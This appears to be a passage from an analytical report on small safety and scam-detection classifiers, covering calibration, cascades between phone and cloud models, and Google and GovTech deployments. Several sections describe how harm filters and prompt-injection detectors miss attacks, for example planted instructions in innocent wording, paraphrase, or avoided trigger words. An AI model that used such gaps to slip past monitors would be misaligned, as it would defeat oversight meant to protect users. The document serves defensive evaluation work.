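The smallest version in each of the three families was the worst calibrated, but the largest ShieldGemma did worse than the middle one. The larger Granite Guardian is also a newer release, so size may not explain all of its advantage. The smallest ShieldGemma let nearly all the lookalikes through mainly because it flags very little overall. The Qwen3Guard results are for its strict setting, which makes false alarms more likely.

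Part of the overconfidence seems to come from surface cues. Lek and colleagues showed filters a request a tenth at a time and recorded the probability of harm after each addition. The probability often jumped from low to nearly certain when one alarming phrase appeared. In one example, moving the words "credit card details" elsewhere in the request reversed some filters' verdicts. Liu and colleagues found that the original Llama Guard gave a blank request a 75.5 percent probability of being safe, but gave a request containing only the word "unsafe" just 18.2 percent.

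Rewording can also change a filter's confidence. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), the scores of smaller filters varied more between paraphrases than those of larger ones. A scam could therefore score above or below a threshold depending on how the sender phrased it.

Lek and colleagues' own filter, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest average ECE, at 8.75 points. It estimates how probable the text would be if it were safe and if it were harmful, then compares the two estimates. Every word contributes to the result, so any single phrase should have less influence. But at 8 billion parameters, the filter is too large for most phones, and nobody seems to have tested the method with a 2-billion-parameter model.

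### Correcting the confidence afterwards

The most common correction, temperature scaling, divides the label scores by a fixed number before converting them into probabilities. In the earlier example, scores of 3 for "scam" and 1 for "safe" gave a scam probability of 0.88. Dividing both scores by 2 lowers it to 0.73. The developer chooses the divisor that makes confidence match accuracy most closely on a set of labelled messages.

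Liu and colleagues chose the divisor on one collection and applied it to the others. WildGuard's average ECE on requests fell only from 14.4 to 14.0 points, and the original Llama Guard's from 28.5 to 26.3. Another method corrects for a filter's bias towards certain labels when the input is blank. It lowered ECE on requests for most filters but raised WildGuard's to 24.1.

Temperature scaling can make the stated probabilities more accurate, but even a perfect divisor would leave the messages in the same order, so it can't help a developer find the mistakes among them. A scam that scores lower than 90,000 harmless messages before the correction still scores lower than them afterwards.

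### Near-certain misses

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured the confidence of three small prompt-injection detectors in the cases they missed. The detectors included both sizes of Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag about 1 percent of the harmless prompts in a standard collection, then kept that threshold for other kinds of text.

The share of attacks that the detectors missed ranged from 1 to 97 percent. In every case with enough misses to measure, the detectors gave the missed attacks an average probability of at least 99 percent of being harmless. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model was at least as confident in its mistakes as the smaller one. A controlled experiment suggested that the detectors respond more to harmful-sounding content than to the presence of a planted instruction, so a planted instruction in innocent words gets a low attack score.

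An ECE computed over a whole test set can hide these misses. On 60 harmful instructions planted in documents and 778 harmless documents, Prompt Guard 2 had a low ECE of 0.062, but on the 60 attacks alone the calibration error was 0.907. The overall figure was low because the detector correctly scored the harmless documents near zero, and they made up 93 percent of the set.

Biswas proves that a group of confident misses can raise the ECE by at most its share of all the texts. A classifier that gave each of the 100,000 messages a scam probability of zero would miss all 100 scams but have an ECE of 0.1 percentage points. Developers therefore need to check confidence on the scams separately.

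### Abstaining when unsure

A classifier abstains when it gives no label because its confidence is too low. For example, an app might label a message a scam if its score is above 0.8, label it harmless if the score is below 0.2, and ask the user or another model about anything in between. Researchers measure coverage, the share of messages that get a label, and risk, the share of those labels that are wrong. Abstaining more often lowers coverage and should also lower risk.

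Passing uncertain cases to a larger model works if the mistakes are concentrated among those cases. A message such as "Is this your parcel?" may get a score of 0.5 because it fits both labels, and the filter is right to pass it on. But a filter that relies on cues such as "account" and "urgent" may give "This is Priya from your bank. Did your new card arrive?" a score of 0.01, because the message contains neither word. The missing cues cause both the wrong label and the high confidence, so the filter doesn't pass the message on.

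Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, found this failure in classifiers that use the frequencies of words and short character sequences. They trained the classifiers on four collections of jailbreaks and tested them on five others. The classifiers confidently labelled 72 percent of the unfamiliar attacks harmless, because words missing from the training data had almost no weight. Unknown words therefore provided little evidence of an attack, and they did not lower the classifiers' confidence.

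A separate model can sometimes give a better warning that a label is wrong. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) used other models to predict whether a harm filter's label was right, given the text and the label. It used 13 collections of texts and always tested the predictor on one left out of its training. On average, the 2-billion-parameter Granite Guardian missed 59 percent of the texts it should have flagged, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard missed 46 percent, and a 20-billion-parameter filter from OpenAI missed 49 percent. These rates are probably high partly because several collections contain planted instructions instead of openly harmful requests.

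The predictors' stated probabilities were unreliable, with an ECE of at least 20 points, but they were useful for ranking labels. The best trained predictor gave a correct label a higher score than an incorrect one 73 to 78 percent of the time. When the filters labeled every case, 33 to 44 percent of their labels were wrong. To reduce the error rate to 10 percent, Faulkner and colleagues could keep only the most trusted 24 to 36 percent of the labels, or 38 to 52 percent for an error rate of 15 percent. On unfamiliar text, a developer would therefore need another way to label about half of the cases or more.

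These figures come from collections with many attacks. When targets are rare, risk is as misleading as accuracy. A filter that never flagged anything would have a risk of only 0.1 percent on the 100,000 messages, even though it missed every scam, so any limit should apply to the share of scams missed.

### Rules for passing a case on

In a cascade, a model that needs little compute examines every case and passes only some to a stronger one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to Viola and Jones, who in 2001 used quick checks to rule out most of an image before running slower ones to detect objects. FrugalGPT (2023) applied it to language models, moving to a more capable model when the estimated quality of an answer was too low. Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) studied when the first model's confidence is enough to decide whether to pass a case on. Confidence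 often works well for this, but it can fail when new inputs differ from the training data, which is also where the recent studies find the worst calibration.

A confidence threshold can decide which messages go to the larger model. One version passes on messages with middling scores, where the small model's classification is uncertain. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes a classifier that stops if its first score is close to 0 or 1 and otherwise continues with calculations that take more compute. Another version passes on every message above a low score, including those the small model confidently classifies as scams, so that every suspected scam gets a second check. This matters when most suspicions are wrong. Neither version passes on a scam that the small model confidently scores as harmless, for example at 0.001.

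Anthropic uses the second version to stop its chatbots from helping with weapons of mass destruction. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the first model's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. This sent about 10 percent of the traffic to a second model that cost three times as much to run. If the second model costs one unit per conversation, then for every 100 conversations the first model costs about 33 units and the second costs 10, so the first accounts for 77 percent of the total. Testers found serious weaknesses at almost the same rate as in an earlier system with a single classifier, but the comparison rests on only five weaknesses in one system and two in the other.

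A later version uses a probe on the chatbot's own vectors as the first step, which adds almost no computation. This version flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic, which would be 50 of the 100,000 messages. A cascade can therefore raise very few alarms, but both steps here run on servers and cover a narrow group of topics. A phone's filter would have to handle a wider range of messages with a much smaller model.

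A **trained router** is a classifier that predicts which model should handle a text. SafeRoute, cited by Majhi and colleagues, was trained to send hard requests to a larger harm filter and easy ones to a smaller filter. Unlike a confidence threshold, a router can learn that the small filter is often wrong about a certain kind of message even when its confidence is high. But it learns this from examples, so the router and the small filter may both get a new kind of scam wrong.

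Faulkner and colleagues suggest passing the least trusted labels to a stronger model, and the predictors they tested could select those labels. However, the most accurate predictors were prompts to GPT-5.4, a large commercial model, and running it on every message would defeat the purpose of a cascade. A much cheaper predictor that used a small network also did fairly well, but its input came from an OpenAI embedding model that runs on a server.

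An app can keep a fixed list of sensitive topics, such as passwords, security codes and payments, and pass every message about them to the larger model, however confident the small model is. This protects against confident mistakes on those topics. Small models are also better at identifying topics than intentions, so they may do this reliably. However, the app would also pass on every genuine bank notice, and if it used a list of words to detect the topics, it would miss requests that avoid those words.

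*SWARM-LLM* (Dahshan, Mamun and Debnath, 2026) combines confidence with something close to such a list. The system uses three small models and a 70-billion-parameter model in the cloud. One small model processes each query first and answers if its uncertainty is low. If its uncertainty is moderate, the small models vote, and if it is high, the query goes to the cloud model. A separate classifier checks for risks such as harmful content or personal data, and any query it flags goes to the cloud model regardless of confidence. About a quarter of the test queries reached the cloud model.

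The risk classifier is also a small model, so the rule can fail when it misses a risk. Sending personal data to the cloud because it is sensitive conflicts with the system's aim of keeping such data local. The right response to a sensitive topic may depend on whether the main danger is a wrong answer or a leak.

No source here compares all three rules on the same messages with a small model on a phone. In their survey *Collaborative Inference and Learning between Edge SLMs and Cloud LLMs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) list misrouted uncertain inputs as a weakness of any system that sends each request to either the small model or the large one.

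### What a cascade catches and misses

Whatever the rule, a developer can describe it by the share of scams and the share of harmless messages it passes on. A scam triggers a warning only if the small model passes it on and the larger model then recognises it:

overall detection = share of scams passed on × larger model's detection rate on those scams

Suppose the small model passes 80 percent of scams and 5 percent of harmless messages to the larger model. Suppose also that the larger model detects 95 percent of the scams it receives and wrongly flags 2 percent of the harmless messages it receives.

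| | Scams | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 100 | 99,900 |
| Passed to the larger model | 80 | 4,995 |
| Flagged by the larger model | 76 | about 100 |

The larger model receives 5,075 messages, about one in 20. Precision is 76 out of 176, or 43 percent, compared with 9 percent for the single classifier. The odds formula gives the same result. The small model multiplies the odds by 80/5, or 16, and the larger one by 95/2, or 47.5, so together they turn odds of 1 to 999 into 760 to 999.

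*Agentic Security* (2026) uses the same method for software that searches for security flaws. In its example, one finding in 20 is real, and a second check raises precision from 14 to 57 percent.

The cascade misses 24 scams, 19 more than the single classifier. The small model fails to pass on 20 of them, and the larger model misclassifies the other four. A perfect larger model would therefore catch at most 80 scams, four more than the current one. Raising the share of scams that the small model passes on from 80 to 95 percent would catch 14 more.

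A lower threshold can raise that share, but it also passes on more harmless messages. If the small model passed on 95 percent of scams and 20 percent of harmless messages, the larger model would receive 20,075 messages. The cascade would catch about 90 scams and raise about 400 false alarms, for a precision of 18 percent. To pass on a scam that the small model confidently labels harmless, however, the developer might have to lower the threshold so far that the small model passes on almost every message.

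Passing cases to a larger model may help only a little. In Majhi and colleagues' cascade, passing 20 percent of the texts to a 130-million-parameter language model raised F1 on unfamiliar attacks only from 0.435 to 0.573. Flagging every text would have given an F1 of about 0.98, because 97 percent of the test texts were attacks. The cascade did much better on familiar attacks, where the first classifier settled 80 percent of cases with almost no loss of accuracy.

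### When both models make the same mistake

The larger model's error rates have to be measured on the messages the small model passes to it. The scams among them may be easier to classify than average, because the small model already flagged them as suspicious. The harmless messages are probably harder, because they include the bank notices and quoted warnings that look most like scams. A model with a false-positive rate of 2 percent on ordinary messages could have a much higher rate on these.

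Suppose the larger model repeats the small model's mistake on a tenth of the 4,995 harmless messages and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. False alarms would then rise from 100 to about 590, and precision would fall from 43 to 11 percent. *Agentic Security* warns that two models from the same family tend to fail on the same inputs, and that giving one model two different prompts adds little except delay. It recommends a second check that differs in some important way, such as a model from another company or a rule based on other evidence. In a scam filter, the rule could check the sender's number or the address behind a link.

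Different kinds of models can make quite different mistakes. On familiar attacks, Majhi and colleagues found an overlap of only 23 percent between the errors of a word-frequency classifier and those of the 130-million-parameter model. But a cascade benefits from this difference only on messages that reach both models. Even if the larger model would have recognised all 20 scams that the small one let through, the cascade would still miss them.

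Those 20 scams are also hard to find afterwards. They are spread among 94,925 messages that the small model didn't pass on, so a random check of 1,000 of those messages would have about a 19 percent chance of including at least one. Developers can better estimate what share of scams the small model misses by running several hundred known scams, including reworded and recent ones, through it alone and counting how many it passes on.

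## How dividing the work between device and cloud moves the safety burden

A company that runs a cascade on its own servers can later check the messages its small model didn't pass on for missed scams. If the small model runs on people's phones, those messages stay there, and the company may never learn that some were scams. Dividing the work therefore affects who can correct a mistake as well as who makes it. The safety burden is the work of catching harmful cases and the responsibility for missed ones. Each part of the system's share depends on who sees the text, who chooses the label and who can notice a miss.

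### Four ways Google divides the work

Chrome, Google's browser, has used Gemini Nano since May 2025 to detect fake technical support pages. The model runs only after a page does something typical of these scams, such as using a browser function that locks the keyboard. According to Google, Chrome then gives the model the page's contents and uses it to extract security signals, such as the page's intent. The device sends these signals to Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites, which makes the final decision on the server.

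Only Chrome users who have turned on Enhanced Protection send these signals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Deploys On-Device AI to Thwart Scams on Chrome and Android* (2025). Everyone else benefits when Google adds a site to its blocklists. Google examines pages on the device partly because the average malicious site exists for less than 10 minutes, so Google's crawlers, which visit sites automatically, may never find it. A site can also show crawlers a harmless page and real visitors the scam. Google announced in *Go behind the browser with Chrome's new AI features* that the check would soon also cover fake virus warnings and fake giveaways.

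Android uses on-device processing both to check calls and text messages for scams and to decide whether to warn the user. According to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* (March 2025), the message feature is on by default and covers only people outside the user's contacts. The call feature is off by default, and it beeps during a call so that both people know it is on. The message feature has since expanded to more than 20 countries, and the call feature to Samsung's Galaxy S26, according to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*. In the US, Canada and the UK, the newest phones also use Google's on-device Gemini model to look for scams that develop slowly, such as a romance that leads to a fake investment.

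The third system comes from Google DeepMind and GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. JJ Geewax and Miguel de Andrés of Google DeepMind described it in a blog post on 14 October 2026, which The Straits Times quotes in *Google DeepMind, GovTech developing first-of-its-kind scam detection AI model for Android users*. The French technology site Clubic explains that the system has two stages, both on the phone. A light program checks incoming messages for suspicious signals. If it finds any, a specially trained Gemma model checks a wider set of messages for signs of manipulation, such as impersonation or unusual requests.

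GovTech released the system on 4 November as a test version of an Android app called AntiScam Pango, according to The Straits Times' *New GovTech-Google DeepMind app flags potential scams by analysing incoming messages* (2026). The app covers WhatsApp, Telegram and ordinary text messages. It explains each warning but doesn't block or delete anything.

The fourth is Enhanced protection, an option in Google Messages that Google also announced on 14 October. When a user turns it on, Gemini models in the cloud judge the intent of unknown senders from the context of the conversation. Gemini Nano checks unfamiliar links on the phone, as Help Net Security's *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* reports. No message is harmful in itself in Google's example, which Engadget's *Android will use Gemini to warn you about scammy messages* describes. A stranger sends a photo with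 a dog, learns that it went to the wrong number, and then asks for the recipient's name.

The cloud check covers phones as old as the Pixel 6, but the link check needs a Pixel 10 or a similarly recent phone, according to Droid Life's *Google Messages Update* (2026). The cloud can therefore give owners of older phones an analysis that their own hardware might not be able to run. By 22 October, the option was reaching Pixel phones, and "hundreds of millions of additional users" were due to get it before the end of the year, according to The Blaze's *Android is beefing up scam protection for texts and calls* (2026).

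| System | Who sees the text | Who decides | Who can notice a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome with Enhanced Protection | The device sees the page, and the server gets signals about it | The server | The user, or Google if another check finds the site |
| Android call and message warnings | The device | The device | The user |
| AntiScam Pango | The device | The device, in two stages | The user |
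| Google Messages with Enhanced protection | The device and the cloud model | The cloud model for intent, the device for links | The user |

The last row shows that a stronger model doesn't necessarily make misses easier to notice. Google promises that nobody at the company can see the messages its cloud models examine. If it keeps that promise, it can't read them to look for missed scams.

### What Google has published about errors

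Google doesn't appear to have published a detection rate or a false-positive rate for any of the four systems. Clubic made the same point about the Singapore model in October, and GovTech released the app in November without adding figures. Google claims that Chrome's Enhanced Protection mode gives users twice as much protection against phishing and scams as the standard mode, but that figure covers the whole mode, not just Gemini Nano. Google also says that Gemini Nano outperformed smaller models in a trial of the call warnings, but gives no numbers.

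Google's published figures don't show what share of scams its warnings catch. Google says Android's defences protect users from more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month, but that total counts every block and warning, whether or not it was right. In a Google survey with the polling company YouGov, Android users reported receiving fewer scam texts than iPhone users. But people can't report scams they failed to recognise, so the survey doesn't measure misses. Counterpoint Research's comparison of the AI protections each phone offered doesn't give the share of scams caught either, nor does an evaluation by Leviathan Security Group that Google paid for.

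Google has also published a success story about a man in California who stayed on the line with someone who knew his name and address and claimed to be from his bank. He hung up when a warning appeared on his phone. This shows that the warnings can work, but one case is not enough to tell how often they do.

There seems to be no documented public case of any of these systems missing a particular scam, either. That is weak evidence of reliability, since victims are best placed to notice a miss but may not know that the filter examined the message. Pango's *Are there messages the app might miss?*, a help page on a Singapore government site, says that the AI sometimes gets it wrong "in both directions" and that users shouldn't treat the absence of an alert as a guarantee.

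### Why even a local filter sees only part of a scam

A filter that runs entirely on the phone still doesn't have access to everything on it. Pango works from notifications, so it can miss messages that arrive in a muted chat or while the user has the chat open. Google's similar check for other companies' chat apps on Pixel phones has the same limit, according to Google's *Protect yourself with spam & scam detection on your Pixel phone*.

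This matters for the scam in which Priya claims on Monday to be from the bank and asks for a code on Friday. By Friday the customer may have the chat open and be replying within seconds. The request for the code might then produce no notification, so the filter would miss the most revealing message. Lianhe Zaobao's *用AI分析手机聊天示警诈骗 政府科技局推新应用Pango* (2026) reports that Pango links messages from the same sender. But notifications normally contain the incoming messages and not the customer's replies, so the model may get only half of the conversation.

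Rules about contacts exclude more messages from checking. Google's message warnings skip people in the user's contacts, so if the customer saves the number as "Priya, bank", the phone would presumably stop checking messages from it. Pango checks saved contacts as well, because someone may have taken over a friend's account (*Will the app warn me about someone in my contacts?*). This closes a gap, but the filter must also check many more harmless messages, so it produces more false alarms at the same error rate.

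A scammer can also get around the filter by changing apps. Pango doesn't cover Messenger, Instagram, WeChat, LINE or Signal. In CNA's *GovTech and Google DeepMind developing real-time detection of AI scams on devices*, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, described how a victim may meet the scammer on social media, move to a messaging app, get a phone call and then send money through a bank. Each company involved could intervene, but none sees every step.

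### Splitting one model or one task

In split inference, one model runs partly on the device and partly on a server. *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the device turns each token into a vector and sends the vectors to the cloud instead of the words. The cloud runs the model's main layers. Each side then computes part of the score for every possible next token, and the device adds the two parts.

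In split inference, every text goes through both halves, so a weak model can't keep messages from reaching a strong one, as it can in a cascade. However, the device controls how much stored information from earlier in the conversation the cloud may use. A cautious privacy setting could exclude Monday's messages from Friday's calculation, and even a very large model would then classify the request for a code without the earlier claim to be from the bank.

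Sending only vectors to the server also makes outside checks harder, because a separate harm filter there would have no text to examine. Developers could train a probe on the vectors, but the people who check its mistakes would still need the original text.

The privacy benefit is limited too. Li and colleagues encrypt the vectors on their way to the cloud, but the cloud has to decrypt them to use them. They assume the cloud's operator follows the rules but may be curious about the contents. Keeping some specially trained parameters on the device makes it harder to reconstruct the words from the vectors, but the researchers don't claim a formal guarantee. Their prototype took up to 46.1 percent less time per token than a simpler split, and its scores on test tasks stayed close to those of the full cloud model. Neither result shows how well a split harm filter would work.

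Another arrangement divides the task instead of the model. A large model in the cloud plans the steps, and a small one on the device carries them out. Suppose the customer tells her phone's assistant, "Help Priya finish setting up my card." The planner might return three steps:

1. Find the latest text message from the bank.
2. Copy the code from it.
3. Send the code to Priya.

The planner has the goal but not the text message, which may warn the customer never to share the code. The device has the message, but if it gets one step at a time, it doesn't have the goal when it copies the code. Each step is something people do every day. The planner might stop if its input showed that Priya was a stranger, and the device might stop if it compared the final step with the warning in the message.

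The survey of small and large models by Senyao Li and colleagues covers ways of dividing a task like this. The drawbacks it lists in its comparison are that someone has to define the parts and that coordinating them takes extra work. It doesn't list the risk that neither model has enough information to recognise harm.

Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens, in split systems or in any of Google's four. Researchers could measure it by having one model judge the same scams three times, with only the information the device has, with only what the cloud has, and with everything. Because the model would stay the same, differences in its results would show how much missing information affects detection, separately from model size.

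### How the weakest part can end up with the burden

A cascade arguably puts the safety burden on its weakest part. The model on the device controls what reaches the stronger model in the cloud. Because the device model is less capable, it is most likely to miss scams that can be recognized only by their meaning. The cloud model would be most useful on those scams, but it never receives the ones the device model misses, and no later step checks them. The customer's protection from subtle scams therefore depends on the device model, however good the cloud model is.

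The first step is arithmetic, since the first model doesn't pass on 20 of every 100 scams and even a perfect second model can't catch those. Evidence from other kinds of filter supports the second step. In BELLS-O, harm filters missed more requests about manipulation than about weapons of mass destruction, and Biswas found that small detectors were highly confident in their misses. Theoretical work also suggests that, in general, a filter weaker than the model it guards can't catch every harmful request that the model would understand. But no published study shows which scams a phone's filter misses.

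The weakest part of the system may be the trigger that decides when the language model runs. In Chrome, Gemini Nano examines a page only after the page does something that triggers the check, such as locking the keyboard. A scam page that avoids every trigger goes unexamined, however well the model could have judged its intent. Chrome's developers run the model sparingly to save computing power, so the device's limits affect safety by restricting when the model runs as well as how large it can be.

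In the Singapore system, the light program that runs first has more than one opportunity to catch a scam, because flagging a single suspicious message makes the Gemma model examine the earlier ones too. If the program had an independent 50 percent chance of flagging each of three messages, it would flag at least one in 87.5 percent of scams (1 − 0.5³). The real figure could be much lower, because a scammer who writes politely and avoids the usual words in one message will probably do the same in the others.

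The extra chances also apply to harmless conversations. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent per message, about 40 percent of harmless 50-message conversations would trigger the Gemma model at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). This would mostly drain the battery, since the user gets a false warning only if Gemma also makes a mistake. The developers could therefore make the first stage sensitive, but how sensitive they made it isn't public.

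The device also often has the best view of an attack, so the argument is wrong to treat it as the weak part in every respect. The phone can examine a malicious page during the ten minutes it exists, in the form the victim sees. As Singapore's minister Jasmin Lau pointed out when she launched Pango, WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption hides suspicious conversations from everyone outside the chat. The phone is one of the few places where a filter can examine them. Replacing the small model with a server that has no access to the text would make detection worse.

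### Ways to catch what the first model misses

The argument is weakest where it claims that nothing later corrects the small model's mistakes. Developers could check a random sample of the messages the model didn't pass on, rely on users to report scams, or use evidence that doesn't depend on the model.

Random audits can measure misses, but they are a poor way to protect individuals. In the earlier example, an auditor would need to check about 13,200 of the withheld messages to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one of the 20 missed scams.

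A large company has more messages to sample, but scams are just as rare among them. Suppose the same filter runs on 100 million messages and withholds about 95 million, including 20,000 scams. If phones sent a random 1 percent of the withheld messages to the larger model, it would receive about 950,000 messages, including about 200 scams. At the earlier detection rate of 95 percent and false-positive rate of 2 percent, it would flag about 190 of those scams and 19,000 harmless messages. People would have to read private conversations to tell the scams from the harmless messages.

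An audit on the phone would avoid some of this. While the phone was charging, the Gemma model could check a random sample of the messages the light program had ignored, and the app could send its makers only the number of disagreements. The makers would learn how often the two stages differ, but not which was right, and scams that both missed wouldn't appear in the count. Neither Google nor GovTech has announced an audit of either kind.

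User reports cost less, and users of ScamShield, Singapore's older anti-scam app, reported 722,865 text messages in its first six months, according to CNA's *More than 722,000 SMSes reported on ScamShield app over last six months*. Police found that about 10 to 15 percent of the reported messages and phone numbers had nothing to do with scams. Many were advertisements for things like private tuition, so the police checked reports before blocking a number.

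User reports are better for correcting false alarms than missed scams. On Pixel phones, a user who gets a warning about a chat message can mark the message "Not a scam" and share it with Google. She gets no such prompt when the phone misses a scam. Google told The Stack that it refines its models using only messages that users have flagged, which protects privacy but leaves out scams that nobody recognised.

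Pango's makers may not learn about false alarms. According to Pango's *What happens if a safe message gets flagged by mistake?*, tapping "Mark as Safe" dismisses the warning and adds the sender to a list that stays on the phone. The app doesn't flag that sender again unless the user removes them from the list. If Priya talks the customer into marking her as safe on Wednesday, the app won't flag her request for a code on Friday. Google's version turns off detection for that conversation, but only "for a while", which limits the damage but doesn't prevent it if the scam moves quickly.

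Pango's training data includes information from ScamShield, which collects reports from the public, so a scam reported in March could help the model recognise a similar one in May. Victims who lose money may also go to the police even if the app never warned them. In these cases, people outside the system eventually find the first model's mistake, but only after the first victims have been harmed.

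The strongest objection to the argument is that a phone can use evidence that doesn't depend on the small model. In Brazil, Android checks with participating banks' apps whether the bank started a call, and hangs up if it didn't. According to Engadget, Android has blocked more than three million fake calls since the service began in June. The check doesn't interpret what the caller says, so a convincing script doesn't help the scammer.

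Servers can also look for scam sites without waiting for a phone to report them. A system run by GovTech and the Singapore police scans more than 600,000 websites a day and disrupts about 20,000 malicious ones a month, according to CNA. Open Government Products, the GovTech team that develops ScamShield, tested the system's link checker and reports that it catches over 90 percent of harmful links, compared with 70 percent for the checker the team was using. The team gives no false-positive rate, so the improvement could partly come from flagging more links overall, including harmless ones.

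These checks cover scams that use a dangerous link, a known number or a fake call from a participating bank. Priya's scam has no link, and she texts from a new number, so they don't cover it. The argument is therefore right about scams that only a reader of the whole conversation could recognise. Apart from the customer's own judgment, the first model is nearly the only safeguard against such a message.

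### Sending every message to the cloud

Developers could avoid the first model's misses by sending everything to the larger model. Google Messages partly does this for users who opt in, but only for conversations with unknown senders. If a smaller check on the phone chooses which of those conversations to send, it can miss some that should be sent. Without such a check, detection depends on the larger model, and the main danger is that someone else could see the messages.

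Private AI Compute, which Google introduced in late 2025, encrypts users' data and processes it in an isolated part of Google's servers. Google says no one but the user can access the data, "not even Google". Encryption alone can't achieve this, because an ordinary language model can only classify decrypted text. Google's promise therefore depends on the isolation, which users can't test for themselves.

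Apple has a similar system, Private Cloud Compute. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apple's devices run models locally when possible and send heavier requests to the private cloud. Apple publishes the software for these servers so that outside researchers can inspect it. Inspecting it can provide evidence that the servers don't keep or leak the text, but researchers would need labelled messages to test whether a scam filter running on them gives the right labels.

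Consent also takes more than turning on a setting, because a conversation contains two people's words and only one of them chooses to send it to the cloud. Google's call warnings partly address this by beeping to alert the other person, even though the call never leaves the phone. Text conversations have no obvious equivalent. The lack of consent hardly matters when the sender is a scammer, but most unknown senders are delivery drivers, new colleagues and people with the wrong number.

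Asking for consent reduces the number of people a better model can help. Suppose the phone's own filter catches 80 percent of scams and the cloud model catches 95 percent. If one user in five opts in, the average across all users rises only to 83 percent (0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 80). Turning on the cloud check for everyone would help more people, but would also upload messages from people who never agreed to it. For end-to-end encrypted chats, the phone would have to send out the decrypted text that the encryption was meant to protect.

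### Working offline, slow updates and missing records

A local filter works without an internet connection, as Pango's *Does anything ever leave my phone?* confirms. Chen and colleagues list weak connections in rural areas and disaster zones among the reasons for running models close to the user. Working offline adds little protection against WhatsApp scams or malicious web pages, which need a connection to reach the phone. It matters most for ordinary text messages and calls, which can arrive without a data connection. A developer who relies on the cloud has to decide what the app does when it can't reach the server. If the app shows no warning, the user may assume the message is safe, so it would be better to tell her that the check didn't run.

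Models are easier to update in the cloud than on phones. A company can replace a model on its servers for everyone at once, while a new model for phones has to reach each device and fit its hardware. Google says it will keep training the Singapore model on new scam tactics, but a phone benefits from that training only after it gets the new version. In the meantime, a scammer can buy the same phone and try different wordings until one goes undetected. Lists of dangerous sites and phone numbers are much smaller than a model, and a company can update them far more often. They can protect a phone with an old model from a known scam site, but not from a new story told in an ordinary conversation.

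Missing records make mistakes difficult to investigate. Google's call feature stores neither the audio nor a transcript, so no one can review a scam call it missed. Text messages usually remain on the phone, but the victim may not know whether the filter checked them, how it scored them or which version of the model was running. Pango can send its makers aggregated information about the scam patterns it detects, but this option is off by default and doesn't cover scams that Pango misses.

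An app could keep a short record on the phone of each check's time, score and model version, and delete it after a month. If she lost money to Priya, the customer could choose to give the record and the messages to the bank or the police. An investigator could then tell whether the light program had missed Friday's request, the larger model had misclassified it, or neither had received it because the chat was open.
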